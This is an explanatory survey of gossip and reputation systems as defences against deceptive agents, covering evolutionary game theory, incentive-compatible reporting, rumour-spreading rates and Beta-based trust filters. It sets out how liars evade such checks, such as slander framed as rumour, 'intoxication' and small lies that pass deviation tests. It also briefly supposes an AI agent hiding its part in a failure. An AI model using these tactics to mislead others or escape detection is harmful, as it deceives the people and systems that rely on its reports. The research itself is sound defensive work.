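# Gossip and Rumour as a Group Defence Against Deceptive Agents

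## What the defence is and where the idea comes from

Gossip is talk about someone who is absent from the conversation, and a group can use it to protect itself against a member who deceives the others. Suppose five purchasing programs, each working for a different firm, consult the same adviser about where to buy computer parts. The adviser secretly earns a commission from a supplier whose parts often fail. It recommends that supplier to the first program, and the parts break within a week. If the first program doesn't tell the other four, the adviser can deceive them in the same way, and each will find out only after buying bad parts. If it does tell them, all five may soon stop consulting the adviser.

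Biologists, economists, sociologists and computer scientists have all studied versions of this defence. They call the participants agents, a word that covers people, trading programs, machines in a network and, more recently, AI systems built on language models. The defence runs through five steps:

1. An agent that followed some advice notices that the advice was bad.
2. It reports this to at least one other agent.
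3. Those who hear the report pass it on to agents who witnessed nothing.
4. Each receiver weighs the report against what it already knows about the adviser and about the agent that sent the report.
5. Agents that find the report credible avoid the adviser.

The steps form a loop because whom the agents consult determines what they can notice next. If everybody avoids an adviser, that adviser cannot deceive anyone, but also cannot show that the first report was wrong.

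Engineers use a very similar chain. *MITRA* (Staab and Muller, 2010) compares computer models of trust and divides their workings into observation, evaluation, fusion (combining one's own evidence with other agents') and decision-making. Errors can enter at each stage. An agent that does not know why something went wrong may mistake an excusable failure, such as a power surge destroying good parts, for a sign of bad character. Otherwise, an agent's own observations are wrong only if its sensors are faulty, whereas a report can also be wrong because the sender is dishonest or incompetent.

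An early simulation gives one reason to accept that extra risk. In *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance*, Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998) simulated agents competing for scarce food. Some followed a norm against attacking others who were eating their own food, and cheaters ignored it, so the norm put only its followers at a disadvantage. The remedy was to let norm followers stop respecting the property of known cheaters. According to Giardini, Conte and Paolucci (2017), in *Reputation for Complex Societies*, norm followers gained no significant advantage from this when each relied on its own memory of who had cheated. They did as well as the cheaters only when they shared this information with one another and the two groups were about equal in size.

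### Deceivers, unreliable agents and reports about them

A deceptive agent gives advice or reports that it knows to be false or misleading, to benefit itself or to do harm. Staab and Muller point out that a sender can also mislead by hiding information, giving only part of it, or giving it out of context. An honest but unreliable agent says what it believes but is often wrong. A buyer whose parts fail may be unable to tell which kind of agent it dealt with.

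A report is a message from one agent to others about how a third agent behaved. Gossip is the exchange of such reports when the third agent takes no part in the conversation. Gossip in this sense may well be true, and it may be praise, though the word has a bad name in ordinary speech. A rumour is a report that agents pass on without having witnessed what it describes, so its source may get lost. Agents then can't tell how many independent witnesses the story has. If three agents warn a fourth about an adviser, and all three heard the story from the same buyer, the fourth has one piece of evidence but may treat it as three. Staab and Muller describe this as the problem of correlated evidence.

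Reputation is what an agent or a group believes about another agent's conduct, based on experience and reports. Some models narrow it to a single trait. In *A Reputation Game Simulation* (2021), reputation means only how honest an agent appears to the others. Every simulated agent aims to appear honest, and agents form their opinions by exchanging messages about one another. Because a sender may be misinformed or deceptive, receivers use probabilistic logic and a few rough rules to decide what to do with a message.

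Gossip protocols are a different subject, despite the name. They spread data through a computer network. At regular intervals, each machine picks another, usually at random, and the two exchange the data they hold. The number of machines that hold a new item roughly doubles with every round, so about 15 rounds are enough to reach 25,000 machines. The item can be a database update or a search query, and it spreads in the same way whether it is true or false. A network could use such a protocol to carry reports about its members, but it would still need a separate way to decide whether to believe them, because the protocol only determines how fast they travel.

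### Image and reputation

In a 2002 book, Rosaria Conte and Mario Paolucci, researchers at Italy's National Research Council, distinguished image from reputation, which ordinary language treats as the same thing. An image is one agent's own evaluation of another, such as a buyer's belief that an adviser is dishonest. A reputation, in their narrower sense, is a belief about what others say, such as the buyer's belief that others call the adviser dishonest. An agent can hold an image and a contrary reputation without contradicting itself. *Repage* (Sabater, Paolucci and Conte, 2006), which describes a program that implements the theory, gives the example "I like that guy, but others say he is a cheater".

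An image turns into a reputation as it becomes less clear whose opinion it is. A buyer may know that three particular colleagues each think badly of the adviser. Or it may know only that those three would each confirm that people speak badly of the adviser. When the buyer can no longer name anyone and knows only that "people say" it, the talk has become a reputation in the full sense.

The distinction changes what a speaker is accountable for. A buyer who says "the adviser is dishonest" vouches for the claim, and the listener can blame the buyer if it proves false. A buyer who says "they say the adviser is dishonest" vouches only that people are saying so, which may be true even if the accusation is baseless. Sabater and colleagues conclude that a reputation can spread through a population even if most members do not believe it. They add that liars therefore do best to present a slander as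 a rumour, whatever they themselves believe.

If agents passed on only what they believe themselves, which might seem safer, they would often have nothing to say. *Exploiting Reputation in Distributed Virtual Environments* (Quattrociocchi and Conte, 2011) brings together simulations of a market in which buyers ask one another about sellers. Each seller has a limited stock and leaves when it runs out, so buyers must keep searching. When buyers exchanged only images, the number of "I don't know" answers rose and stayed high. When they exchanged reputations as well, these answers eventually became rarer, and buyers reached the same quality of goods sooner.

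The experimenters then let some informants lie. Exchanging reputations still led to better purchases on average than exchanging images alone, until about 60 per cent of informants were liars. Above that share the advantage disappeared, because the evaluations that spread by this faster route were now mostly false. The 60 per cent figure comes from one simulated market and probably does not apply to others, but the trade-off behind it is more general. Passing on evaluations that nobody vouches for gives agents more information but also makes it easier for liars to mislead them.

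Quattrociocchi and Conte observe that most other computer models treat an agent's own opinion and the talk it has heard as the same kind of evaluation. "Reputation" in its usual, wider sense covers both.

### The donation game and the value of being known

So far the adviser has had every reason to cheat. Evolutionary theorists ask what could give it a reason not to, and their standard tool is the donation game. One player, the donor, can pay a cost *c* so that another player, the recipient, gains a benefit *b*, where *b* is greater than *c*. Honest advice fits the pattern: the adviser gives up a commission, and the buyer gains parts that work. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* sets out the payoffs when two players each decide whether to help the other:

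| A player's own choice | The other player helps | The other player refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Help | *b* − *c* | −*c* |
| Refuse | *b* | 0 |

Refusing saves a player *c*, whatever the other player does. Yet each player gains *b* − *c* if both help and nothing if both refuse. If the same two players meet repeatedly, each can help or refuse according to what the other did before. Strangers who meet only once cannot do this, so theorists turn to indirect reciprocity, which means helping those who are known to have helped others.

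Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, gave this idea a simple form. Each player has an image score that starts at zero, rises by one when the player helps someone and falls by one when it refuses. Each player's strategy is a number *k*, and it helps only recipients whose score is at least *k*. Players with a very low *k* help everybody, and those with a very high *k* help nobody. At the end of each generation, players leave offspring in proportion to their winnings. In one run with 100 players, a benefit of 1, a cost of 0.1 and an average of 2.5 interactions per lifetime, *k* = 0 had displaced all other strategies after 166 generations. Players with this strategy help newcomers and everyone else whose score is not negative.

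Cooperation was less durable when offspring occasionally adopted a random strategy. Players who helped everybody were at no disadvantage in the cooperative population, so their numbers grew by chance. Refusers then exploited them and took over, until players who checked scores drove the refusers back and the cycle began again. A group that relies on warnings faces a similar problem. When there are no deceivers, members who ignore warnings do as well as those who heed them, so the defence can weaken unnoticed.

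In those runs everybody knew every score. Nowak and Sigmund also tried a version in which only the recipient and about ten randomly chosen onlookers learned what a donor had done. Cooperative strategies then made up 90 per cent of the population over time in groups of 20, where ten onlookers are half the group. They made up 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100, where ten onlookers are a tenth of the group.

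How much do players have to know? Nowak and Sigmund worked out the answer for a version with only two scores, good and bad, which depend on what the player last did as a donor. Let *q* be the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score, and let donors who do not know it give the benefit of the doubt. Now put a single refuser with a bad score among players who help only the good. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, the refuser pays nothing and gets help only from a donor who does not know its score, which is worth *b*(1 − *q*) on average. Each of the others pays *c* and receives *b*. Helping is therefore the better policy if

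*b* − *c* > *b*(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*.

The chance that a donor knows a recipient's reputation must exceed the donor's loss from helping divided by the recipient's gain. If the loss is a tenth of the gain, donors must know the reputations of more than one recipient in ten.

This condition is necessary for cooperation but not sufficient. A refuser begins with a good score and profits from it until its first refusal, so the game has to last long enough for the bad score to hurt. The average number of rounds per generation must exceed (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*). With a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.1, the minimum is about 1.2 rounds if every score is known, 3 rounds if *q* is 0.2, and 21 rounds if *q* is 0.11, just above the limit. Enough players must also check scores at the start, because refusers win if the share of checkers is below a certain level.

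Gossip enters the formula through *q*. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) describes a framework in which some members of the population observe an encounter and may inform others, so a player can know the reputation of someone it has never watched. But the formula assumes that what a donor knows is true. A false report also makes a donor feel informed, but it doesn't help the donor tell helpers from refusers. The game is also milder than the case of the dishonest adviser, because a refuser only withholds a benefit, while a deceiver leaves its victim worse off than before.

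### Two lines of work

The evolutionary line of research is older than image scoring. *Stern-Judging* traces the term indirect reciprocity to the biologist Richard Alexander, and notes that Sugden and Kandori had already studied the mechanism in economics as a way for a community to enforce good conduct. Nowak and Sigmund themselves pointed out a weakness in image scoring, which is that a player loses a point for turning away a known cheater, just as it would for turning away an honest stranger. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that in later theorists' models, cooperation under image scoring broke down once players sometimes failed to give help they meant to give. Ohtsuki and Iwasa then searched systematically for rules that survive such errors and found eight, now known as the "leading eight". *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity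 under noise* explains that a rule of this kind combines an action rule for how to treat someone with a given reputation and an assessment rule for how a player's reputation changes after it acts. Some simulations in this tradition include players who lie about one another.

Engineers came to the problem through open computer systems. *Believing others* (Sen, 2002) describes these as having no central control over agents that mostly pursue their own interests. The best-known reputation systems are still centralised. On eBay, traders send ratings to the site, which turns them into a score. Giardini and colleagues note that these ratings lean heavily towards praise, and contrast this system with one that Yu and Singh proposed in 2000. In that design, agents pass warnings about bad partners from neighbour to neighbour, and an agent that meets a stranger can ask for testimony through a chain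 of referrals. In Yu and Singh's experiments, the reputation of cheaters fell rapidly, while that of cooperative agents rose slowly and almost linearly. But agents could not combine their own experience with reports from others, so they might be slow to react when a long-standing partner suddenly began to cheat. Bayesian systems treat reputation as a probability and update it as evidence comes in.

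Whether a group should rely on gossip depends on more than a favourable cost-to-benefit ratio and a working channel for warnings. It also depends on when the loop stops deceivers, who can send reports too, and on whom else the loop hurts, since an honest agent's mistakes can look just like a deceiver's lies.

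## From bad advice to a report that others hear

### What a client must be able to observe

A client can report bad advice only if it sees how the advice turned out soon enough to warn others and can trace the result to the adviser. The adviser that deceived the five purchasing programs was careless, since the parts it recommended broke within a week and the buyer knew where the advice came from. A more careful deceiver would recommend parts that last two years. By the time they broke, it might have advised hundreds of other buyers, and the first buyer might blame the failure on its own heavy use.

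If an adviser tells a buyer to avoid an honest supplier and the buyer obeys, the buyer never finds out that the supplier's parts were good. It is therefore safer for a deceiver to steer buyers away from a rival than towards bad goods.

Even a prompt and visible outcome may be due to chance. In *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, Jurca and Faltings give the example of a homeowner who hires a plumber. Four plumbers in five are good. A good plumber does a job well 90 per cent of the time, and a bad one 15 per cent of the time. Out of 100 such jobs, the 80 done by good plumbers include 8 failures, and the 20 done by bad plumbers include 17. So after one failed job, there is still a 32 per cent chance (8 in 25) that the plumber is good. A second failure by the same plumber would cut that chance to about 5 per cent. Two clients who share their experiences may therefore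 have enough evidence to judge a plumber, which one client rarely has.

Tracing a failure to its cause is hard when many agents contribute to the result. In wireless networks whose devices relay one another's messages, a device that discards messages on purpose can look like one that is congested or has moved out of range. Buchegger, Mundinger and Le Boudec, in *Reputation Systems for Self-Organized Networks*, list this difficulty among the basic problems of reputation systems, though their mathematical model assumes that observers can tell misconduct from good conduct.

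Teams of AI agents have the same difficulty. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together, and noted which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. They then tested automated ways to identify both. The best result was 53.5 per cent accuracy for the agent and 14.2 per cent for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. The tests date from May 2025 and used models, such as OpenAI's o1, that are now far behind the best. But an agent trying to hide its part in a failure would presumably be harder to identify than one that made a mistake.

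### Why a client might stay silent or lie

A client that notices bad advice often gains nothing by reporting it. It has already suffered the loss, and writing a report takes effort. The adviser might also retaliate by refusing further service or by spreading a false report about the client.

Competition makes silence even more attractive. Jurca and Faltings, in *An Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanism*, point out that any truthful report helps the reporter's rivals. If the five purchasing programs work for competing firms, the first victim may prefer to let the other four buy bad parts too. Praise can also hurt the reporter by increasing demand for something scarce. For example, parents who recommend their babysitter may find the sitter booked next time. Praise also makes the reporter look slightly worse by comparison. A false complaint has the opposite effects, so a selfish agent has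 a reason to make one.

Jurca and Faltings acknowledge that people report honestly more often than this reasoning suggests, and some deployed AI agents have warned others without being asked. Jurca and Faltings worry about software built to maximise its owner's gain, which would make false reports whenever it could profit from them.

People who speak up are not a random sample. Jurca and Faltings (2009) cite research on Amazon, where most ratings of books and CDs are either very good or very bad. When experimenters asked people about the same items under controlled conditions, most opinions fell in the middle. People with moderate views apparently don't post them. A blatant fraud will probably still provoke reports, but an adviser whose recommendations are only slightly worse than they should be may never annoy anyone enough to be reported.

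### Paying for reports that agree

One remedy is to pay for reports. Since nobody can check a report against the truth, the payment has to depend on what other agents report. In Jurca and Faltings's scheme, broker programs buy and sell reports. An agent pays a broker for the record of a possible partner, deals with that partner, and then sells the broker a report on whether the partner cooperated or cheated. The broker pays only if the next report about the same partner is identical. These payments use a special currency, and an agent that runs out of it can no longer use the brokers.

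If the next reporter will tell the truth, the report most likely to earn money is the one that correctly predicts what the partner will do next. Honesty therefore pays if conduct comes in streaks, so that a partner that has just cheated or cooperated is more likely than not to do the same again. Jurca and Faltings prove that this condition is enough for the scheme to work. They also prove that no payment based on later reports can work if the partner cheats at a fixed rate that everybody knows. For example, if an adviser is known to cheat one client in ten, a client it has just cheated should expect the next one to be satisfied, and a truthful complaint would go unpaid nine times out of ten. The scheme is therefore weakest against deceivers that cheat rarely, which are also the hardest to notice.

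Jurca and Faltings simulated 5,000 agents and ten brokers, with about 1,000 games per agent. An agent that had just cheated had a 60 per cent chance of cheating again, so the condition held. The brokers' information prevented about 40 per cent of the encounters in which somebody would have cheated. When a tenth of the agents always lied in their reports and another tenth lied half the time, both groups eventually ran out of the special currency. In theory, honest reports earn more than false ones if fewer than half of all reports are false.

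This result assumes that agents do not coordinate their reports. An agent can inflate its own reputation with the help of a single partner that files fake praise, as Jurca and Faltings concede. Their later paper shows that the problem runs deeper, using the plumber again. A client receives $2.62 for a negative report and $1.54 for a positive one, in each case only if another client's report agrees. If the other client is honest, the expected payments are:

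| The client's experience | Negative report | Positive report |
|---|---|---|
| Bad work | $1.60 | $0.60 |
| Good work | $0.34 | $1.34 |

Honesty earns a dollar more than lying in both rows, and an honest report earns about $1.40 on average. But if all clients agree to report "good" whatever happens, their reports always match and each earns $1.54 per report. The most profitable plan is for all of them to report "bad" about every plumber, which earns each client $2.62 per report.

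Comparing each report with several others makes collusion harder. In the plumber example, Jurca and Faltings found that four reports are enough to design payments that make honesty the only stable policy all clients could share. If only some clients collude and the rest are honest, payments can still make honesty the best choice for each colluder, provided that colluders are no more than half of the reporters. In 5,000 randomly generated cases, the cost of these payments rose steeply once the scheme had to withstand collusion by more than about a third of the reporters.

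Payments of this kind also work poorly when clients gossip, because they reward a client for using its own experience to predict what others will report. Jurca and Faltings prove that no such scheme can strictly favour honesty if clients talk after their purchases and before they report. A client that already knows what the others will report doesn't need its own experience to predict it. A group could avoid this by collecting reports privately before anyone discusses them, but this would delay warnings.

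In *A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, Buchegger and Le Boudec (2004) decided against punishing reporters who disagree with everyone else. The first witness to see a respected agent misbehave will contradict what everyone believes, so punishing such reports would silence the witnesses from whom the group has most to learn. Their system only gives less weight to reporters it has classified as untrustworthy.

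### Lies among competing gossipers

In *Truth, Lies and Gossip*, Peters and Fonseca tested how much people lie in their reports when they are free to. They put 320 people in 20 groups, each with eight investors and eight trustees. In each of 20 rounds, an investor received 10 tokens and chose how many to send to a trustee. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. The investor then wrote to the next investor who would meet that trustee, stating how many tokens had gone each way. Investors could write any numbers, and trustees knew about the messages but never saw them.

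Everyone had a colour, red or blue. In ten groups, red and blue investors competed, and each member of the side that earned more won a bonus of 5 Australian dollars. In the other ten groups, colour made no difference and everybody got the same bonus.

About 26 per cent of all messages were false. In the competing groups, investors lied in 43 per cent of messages to the other side and 20 per cent of messages to their own side. Without competition, the figures were 19 and 21 per cent, so roughly one message in five was a lie even when lying brought no bonus. When investors who had sent tokens made a trustee look worse by lying, they claimed to have got back 3.4 tokens on average but had really got back 8.7.

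Receivers gave gossip less weight when groups competed. Without competition, a message that a trustee had returned half the tokens rather than none raised the next investment by 5.2 tokens. In the competing groups, the increase was 3.4 tokens if the message came from the receiver's own side and 1.7 if it came from the other. Trustees did not measurably exploit gossip's weaker influence on investors. They returned 34 per cent of what they received in the competing groups and 37 per cent in the others, a gap that could easily be chance. Investors' overall level of trust did not measurably differ either.

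Peters and Fonseca suggest that the trustees failed to notice how little effect the messages had. Trustees in both kinds of group were about equally concerned for their reputations. In earlier experiments, people quickly exploited the situation once somebody told them that gossip had little effect. So the result is only limited reassurance for groups of software agents, which could notice this by keeping statistics on how others treat them after good and bad conduct.

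Some of the lies also did no harm to the defence. Peters and Fonseca separate lies that reverse the verdict, such as calling a fair trustee a cheat, from exaggerations, which make a fair trustee sound generous or a mean one sound worse. Investors who explained their lies said they reversed verdicts to harm the reader, and exaggerated to help the reader or to see the trustee get what it deserved. In the groups without competition, exaggerated messages led the next investor to reward good conduct and punish bad conduct more strongly than truthful messages did. Reversed verdicts cost fair trustees a significant part of their earnings. Liars in these groups also preferred to make trustees look worse, whereas some agents built on language models have preferred positive gossip.

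### How fast a warning spreads

A client that has decided to warn the others can spread the news through a gossip protocol. In the simplest one, called push, every agent that knows the news tells one randomly chosen agent in each round. The number of informed agents can at most double each round, so at most 64 agents know after six rounds, and a group of 100 needs at least seven rounds.

In practice it takes longer, because many messages go to agents that have already heard. After seven rounds, only about 60 of the 100 will know. Near the end almost everybody is passing on the news, but a particular uninformed agent still has a 37 per cent chance of being missed in each round. The number of uninformed agents therefore shrinks to about 37 per cent of its previous size each time. For *n* agents, the doubling phase takes about log₂ *n* rounds and the final phase about ln *n*. *Randomized Rumor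 Spreading Revisited (Long Version)* (2023) proves that the expected total is

log₂ *n* + ln *n*,

give or take a constant that does not grow with the group. For 100 agents the formula gives about 11 rounds, and for a million about 34. Daknama, Panagiotou and Reisser (2020), in *Asymptotics for Push on the Complete Graph*, worked out the remaining term, which for large groups varies by only about 0.0002.

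This simple method repeats many messages. In a group of 100, push gossip sends more than 400 messages in 11 rounds, although 99 would be enough if nobody heard the news twice. *Asymptotically Optimal Randomized Rumor Spreading* (2010) describes a protocol that comes close to the minimum in both rounds and messages. Push gossip has the advantage that it keeps working when some agents or messages fail.

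Suppose an adviser has 100 clients, and three bad experiences are enough to conclude that it is deceptive. If each client learns alone, they will have 300 bad experiences in all. If they share their reports and believe them, the group will have three, plus any that occur while the news spreads.

The size of that last part depends on how often clients consult the adviser. When one client has put together the three complaints and starts to spread the verdict by push gossip, the rounds that the other clients spend uninformed add up to about 670. If each client consults the adviser once every 100 rounds, this leads to about 7 more bad experiences, for a total of 10 instead of 300. If each consults it once every 10 rounds, there are about 67 more, for a total of 70. If every client consults it in every round, all of them will have had their three bad experiences before most have heard the verdict,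 so gossip saves very little.

A long delay before bad advice shows its effects can do more harm than slow gossip. If 100 clients each consult the adviser once every 100 rounds, there is about one consultation per round. If the bad parts it recommends take 50 rounds to fail, about 50 clients will have bought them before the first can report a failure. Spreading the warning in 7 rounds instead of 11 would then make little difference. The calculation also assumes that the reports are true. An honest adviser would lose its 100 clients just as quickly if everyone believed a false verdict.

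Agents can also use a pull protocol, in which those that lack the news ask for it. This suits a client about to consult an unfamiliar adviser. Khan, Habiba and Khan (2025), in *A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI*, propose combining push and pull in large systems of AI agents, with urgent news travelling at full speed and routine updates held back. They present this as a research agenda and list trust and outdated information among the open problems. For instance, a warning about an adviser could keep circulating long after the adviser has been repaired.

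### Averaging opinions without a centre

Instead of passing on individual complaints, agents can work out what the whole group thinks. Bachrach, Parnes and colleagues (2008), in *Gossip-based aggregation of trust in decentralized reputation systems*, describe a way to do this without a central database. Every agent keeps a private score between 0 and 1 for each agent it may deal with. When one of them wants to know the average score of an adviser, all of them run an algorithm called Push-Sum:

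1. Each agent starts with two numbers, a sum equal to its private score for the adviser and a weight of 1.
2. In every round, it keeps half of both numbers and sends the other half to a randomly chosen agent.
3. It adds whatever it receives to what it kept.
4. Its estimate of the average is its sum divided by its weight.

If two agents with scores of 0.2 and 0.8 each send half of their sum and weight to the other, both end up with a sum of 0.5 and a weight of 1, which gives the correct average. The agents only move sums and weights around, so the group's totals never change, and repeated mixing brings every agent's ratio close to the true average. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of agents and the logarithm of the required precision, so a very exact answer takes only a little longer than a rough one. Lost messages slow the process but do not make the result wrong,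 provided the sender notices the loss and returns the message to itself.

A client can use this to check whether an adviser's average exceeds some minimum. The client starts with a rough estimate and refines it until the answer is clear. An adviser far above the minimum passes at once, while one just above it has to wait. Bachrach and colleagues argue that this gives agents a reason to keep a spotless reputation rather than an adequate one, since they lose business while they wait.

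The paper leaves open how agents arrive at their private scores, and averaging those scores can hide harm to a few clients. Suppose an adviser cheats 5 of its 100 clients and serves the other 95 well. If the victims score it 0 and the rest score it 1, its average is 0.95. A detailed complaint from one of the five might warn similar clients better than that average would.

### One complaint heard by two routes

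Push-Sum counts every score exactly once because agents hand over half of what they hold instead of copying it. Ordinary gossip copies reports, so a receiver may mistake one buyer's complaint for several. This is the problem of correlated evidence that Staab and Muller describe.

Krishnamurthy and Hoiles (2015), in *Online Reputation and Polling Systems*, call this data incest and show that an agent can mistake its own opinion for independent support. For example, a diner rates a restaurant as excellent on a website. Someone else sees the rating, goes there, and also leaves a good rating, partly because of the first. The first diner returns to the site, sees that another person agrees, and enters a second good rating.

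The plumber example shows how much harm this can do. A client that trusts one report of a bad job as much as its own experience should put the probability that the plumber is good at 32 per cent. If it hears the same report by two routes and treats them as independent, that probability falls to 5 per cent, and with three routes it falls below 1 per cent. Even a good plumber fails one job in ten, so a single such failure can leave the client almost certain that a good plumber is bad, even though nobody has lied.

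Krishnamurthy and Hoiles give an algorithm that removes the repeated part, but it requires knowing who passed information to whom and works only if the network of these contacts meets certain conditions. They also describe how, even when nobody counts anything twice, agents who decide one after another and see only their predecessors' choices eventually all make the same choice, whatever they have observed privately. A few early clients who avoid an adviser may therefore lead everyone to avoid it. Something similar may have happened in the trust game. In 23 per cent of the cases in which an investor sent a trustee nothing, the investor had first received a message that the previous investor had sent nothing either, which is no evidence about what the trustee would have done.

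### How rumours lose their sources

A receiver could spot a repeated story if each version named the original witness, but people tend to drop that information. In *It happened to a friend of a friend*, Altay, Claidière and Mercier (2020) ran four online studies with 1,824 participants and used the results to simulate longer chains. The rumours were about dangers such as an escaped bear or a serial killer. Some versions gave only a friend as the source, and others added somebody in a position to know, such as a friend's father who worked at the zoo.

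In the first study, participants rated how sure they were that a rumour was true, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.1 when the rumour came from a friend of a friend with inside knowledge, 3.4 when it came from just "a friend", and 3.3 when the knowledgeable person was one step further away. A repeat of the study found smaller differences in the same direction. A closer source therefore makes a rumour more convincing.

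In the next two studies, participants were asked to pass the rumour on to their best friend and explain how they knew about it. Most shortened the chain of sources, although an accurate answer would always have added a link. Participants who mentioned a knowledgeable source usually placed it two steps away, regardless of how far away it was in the version they heard. The rest usually credited only "a friend".

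In the larger of these studies, with 694 usable answers, participants left out a knowledgeable source in 36.5 per cent of cases and invented one in 3.1 per cent. One participant heard from a friend of a friend that some people had fallen ill from supermarket milk, but passed on that a friend of a friend had caught the infection, which turned the source of the story into its victim.

If each person hears a rumour once and tells one other person, these rates imply that attributions to knowledgeable sources mostly disappear. In the simulated chains, about 80 per cent of rumours ended up attributed to "a friend". But people often hear a rumour several times. Altay and colleagues estimated that an attribution to a knowledgeable friend of a friend has a 0.45 probability of surviving one retelling. If everyone hears the rumour from two people, each person who uses the attribution passes it on to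 2 × 0.45 = 0.9 new people on average, and it dies out. With three people the average is 1.35, and it persists. So the repetition that leads receivers to count one complaint several times also keeps an impressive source attached to it, even though that source is further away than the speaker says.

Some rumours are more reliable. Altay and colleagues cite studies in which soldiers' and co-workers' rumours about their own working lives were nearly always true. In such groups, people say who told them, and listeners know that person and can complain if the story proves false.

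Some computer systems avoid the problem by forbidding rumours. In the network that Buchegger and Le Boudec designed, each device rates others using its own observations and other devices' reports, but publishes only its own observations, so a receiver can get a complaint only from a device that observed the misconduct. Looking back on their simulations and mathematical models, Buchegger and colleagues concluded that passing on second-hand reports did not make reputations more accurate or available sooner, and that it created "a spiral of self-reinforcing information" which liars could exploit.

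That conclusion seems to conflict with Quattrociocchi and Conte's simulated market, where buyers found good sellers sooner when they also exchanged hearsay. The difference may be due to how the agents communicate. A wireless device can broadcast what it saw to all its neighbours at once, and they are the ones that need to know. A buyer that must contact others one at a time would need 99 rounds to warn 99 clients by itself, but only about 11 if the clients it warns also warn others.

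Software agents could spread reports quickly and still keep the source known if they forwarded each report unchanged, with proof of who wrote it. The brokers of Jurca and Faltings already require something close to this. Before two agents deal with each other, each uses a secret key to sign two versions of its own record, one with a good report added and one with a bad report added. Afterwards the other agent submits one version to the broker, which can verify the signature. This prevents agents from filing complaints about others they never dealt with. If receivers could also identify the reporter, they could count each witness once, though they would still have to judge whether it was telling the truth.

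## Weighing reports when some reporters lie

A receiver that knows who wrote a report still has to decide how far to believe it. It can compare the report with its own opinion of the accused, with the reporter's past accuracy, or with what other reporters say. Each comparison filters out some lies but also some true warnings.

### Keeping score with a Beta distribution

Buchegger and Le Boudec's system relies mainly on the receiver's own opinion. They designed it for wireless devices, but it would work the same way for clients and advisers. Each client keeps two counts for every adviser, α for bad advice and β for good. Both start at 1, so after one bad and nine good pieces of advice the counts are 2 and 10.

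The two counts define a Beta distribution, written Beta(α, β), a curve that shows how probable each possible rate of misbehaviour is, given the evidence so far. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. As observations accumulate, the curve narrows around the true rate. The client estimates this rate as the mean of the curve, α/(α + β). Beta(2, 10) and Beta(20, 100) both have a mean of 0.17, but the second curve is much narrower because it rests on more evidence. The client classifies the adviser as misbehaving once the mean reaches a chosen limit, such as 0.5.

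Old evidence fades. Before the client adds a new observation, it multiplies both counts by a factor *u* slightly below 1:

α becomes *u*α + *s*, and β becomes *u*β + (1 − *s*),

where *s* is 1 for bad advice and 0 for good. Buchegger and Le Boudec suggest setting *u* to 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of observations over which an adviser's conduct probably stays the same. If that number is 100, *u* is 0.99. Fading stops an adviser from living off a good reputation that it earned long ago. The counts also shrink when the client observes nothing, so a bad reputation does not last for ever.

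The client keeps a separate pair of counts for each agent's reports. These counts track reporter trust, which Buchegger and Le Boudec separate from reputation because an agent can do its main job perfectly and still lie about others.

### The deviation test

From time to time, every agent publishes the counts from its own observations. A client that receives such a report about an adviser takes these steps:

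1. It compares the mean of the report with the mean of its own counts for the adviser. If the two differ by *d* or more, the report fails the deviation test.
2. It records the result in its reporter trust for the sender.
3. If the report passed, or if the client already trusts the sender, it multiplies the reported counts by a small weight *w* and adds them to its own.
4. Otherwise it ignores the report.

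Suppose *d* is 0.25, *w* is 0.1, and the client's own counts are Beta(2, 10). Two reports arrive from senders it does not yet trust:

| Report | Mean | Difference from 0.17 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(19, 3), from 18 bad and 2 good experiences | 0.86 | 0.70 | Rejected |
| Beta(4, 8), from 3 bad and 7 good experiences | 0.33 | 0.17 | Accepted |

The accepted report changes the client's counts to Beta(2.4, 10.8), which raises the mean only from 0.17 to 0.18. If the harsher report had come from a trusted sender, the counts would have changed to Beta(3.9, 10.3), with a mean of 0.27. If the client had gone through the same 20 experiences itself, the mean would have been 0.63.

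The rejected report may be true. For example, the adviser may have served everybody well for a while and just begun to cheat, with the witness among its first victims. The client then ignores an accurate warning and also lowers its trust in the witness. Suppose the adviser now cheats the client every time. If we ignore fading, the client's own estimate reaches 0.5 after 8 bad experiences and comes within 0.25 of the report after 14. A client that leaves at 0.5 will be gone by then, so this warning can't help it.

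The test more readily accepts reports from witnesses that also dealt with the adviser when it behaved better. A witness that starts with the same Beta(2, 10) and publishes its counts after every bad experience will pass the test the first five times, because its record worsens gradually. Each of those reports moves the client's estimate slightly in the right direction.

A client can also accept a report that fails the test if it trusts the sender. Suppose it trusts senders whose estimated rate of deviating reports is below 0.25. A new sender starts at 0.5 and needs three passing reports in a row to qualify. After ten passing reports, a sender can send two that fail without losing the client's trust, but a third would lose it. An honest witness with a good record can therefore raise an alarm that contradicts what everyone believes.

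A patient liar can do the same. It can even build its record without observing anything, by repeating others' published reports as if they were its own observations. Buchegger and Le Boudec call this intoxication. They expect fading to limit the damage, and note that a liar that repeats the common opinion also strengthens the belief it will later want to overturn.

They also argue that a lie small enough to pass the test can do little harm. That is true of a single lie, but small lies can add up. Suppose a liar can guess the client's current estimate, always reports a figure just under 0.25 worse, and claims ten observations each time. If the client makes no observations of its own in the meantime, 30 such reports will push its estimate from 0.17 to 0.5. Since they all pass the test, the client will also come to trust the liar.

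### Detection times and false accusations in simulations

Buchegger and Le Boudec (2003), in *Coping with False Accusations in Misbehavior Reputation Systems for Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, simulated 25 to 100 agents on a grid and measured how long it took for every agent to detect every misbehaving one. Each agent watched its neighbours (at most eight), exchanged counts with others, and moved. This version had no reporter trust and used a deviation limit of 0.5.

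Agents that relied only on their own observations were the slowest to detect misbehaving agents. Agents that believed every report were faster, but many of them also condemned innocent agents. Agents that used the deviation test were still much faster than those without reports, and their advantage grew with the size of the network, because they more often heard about a misbehaving agent before they met it.

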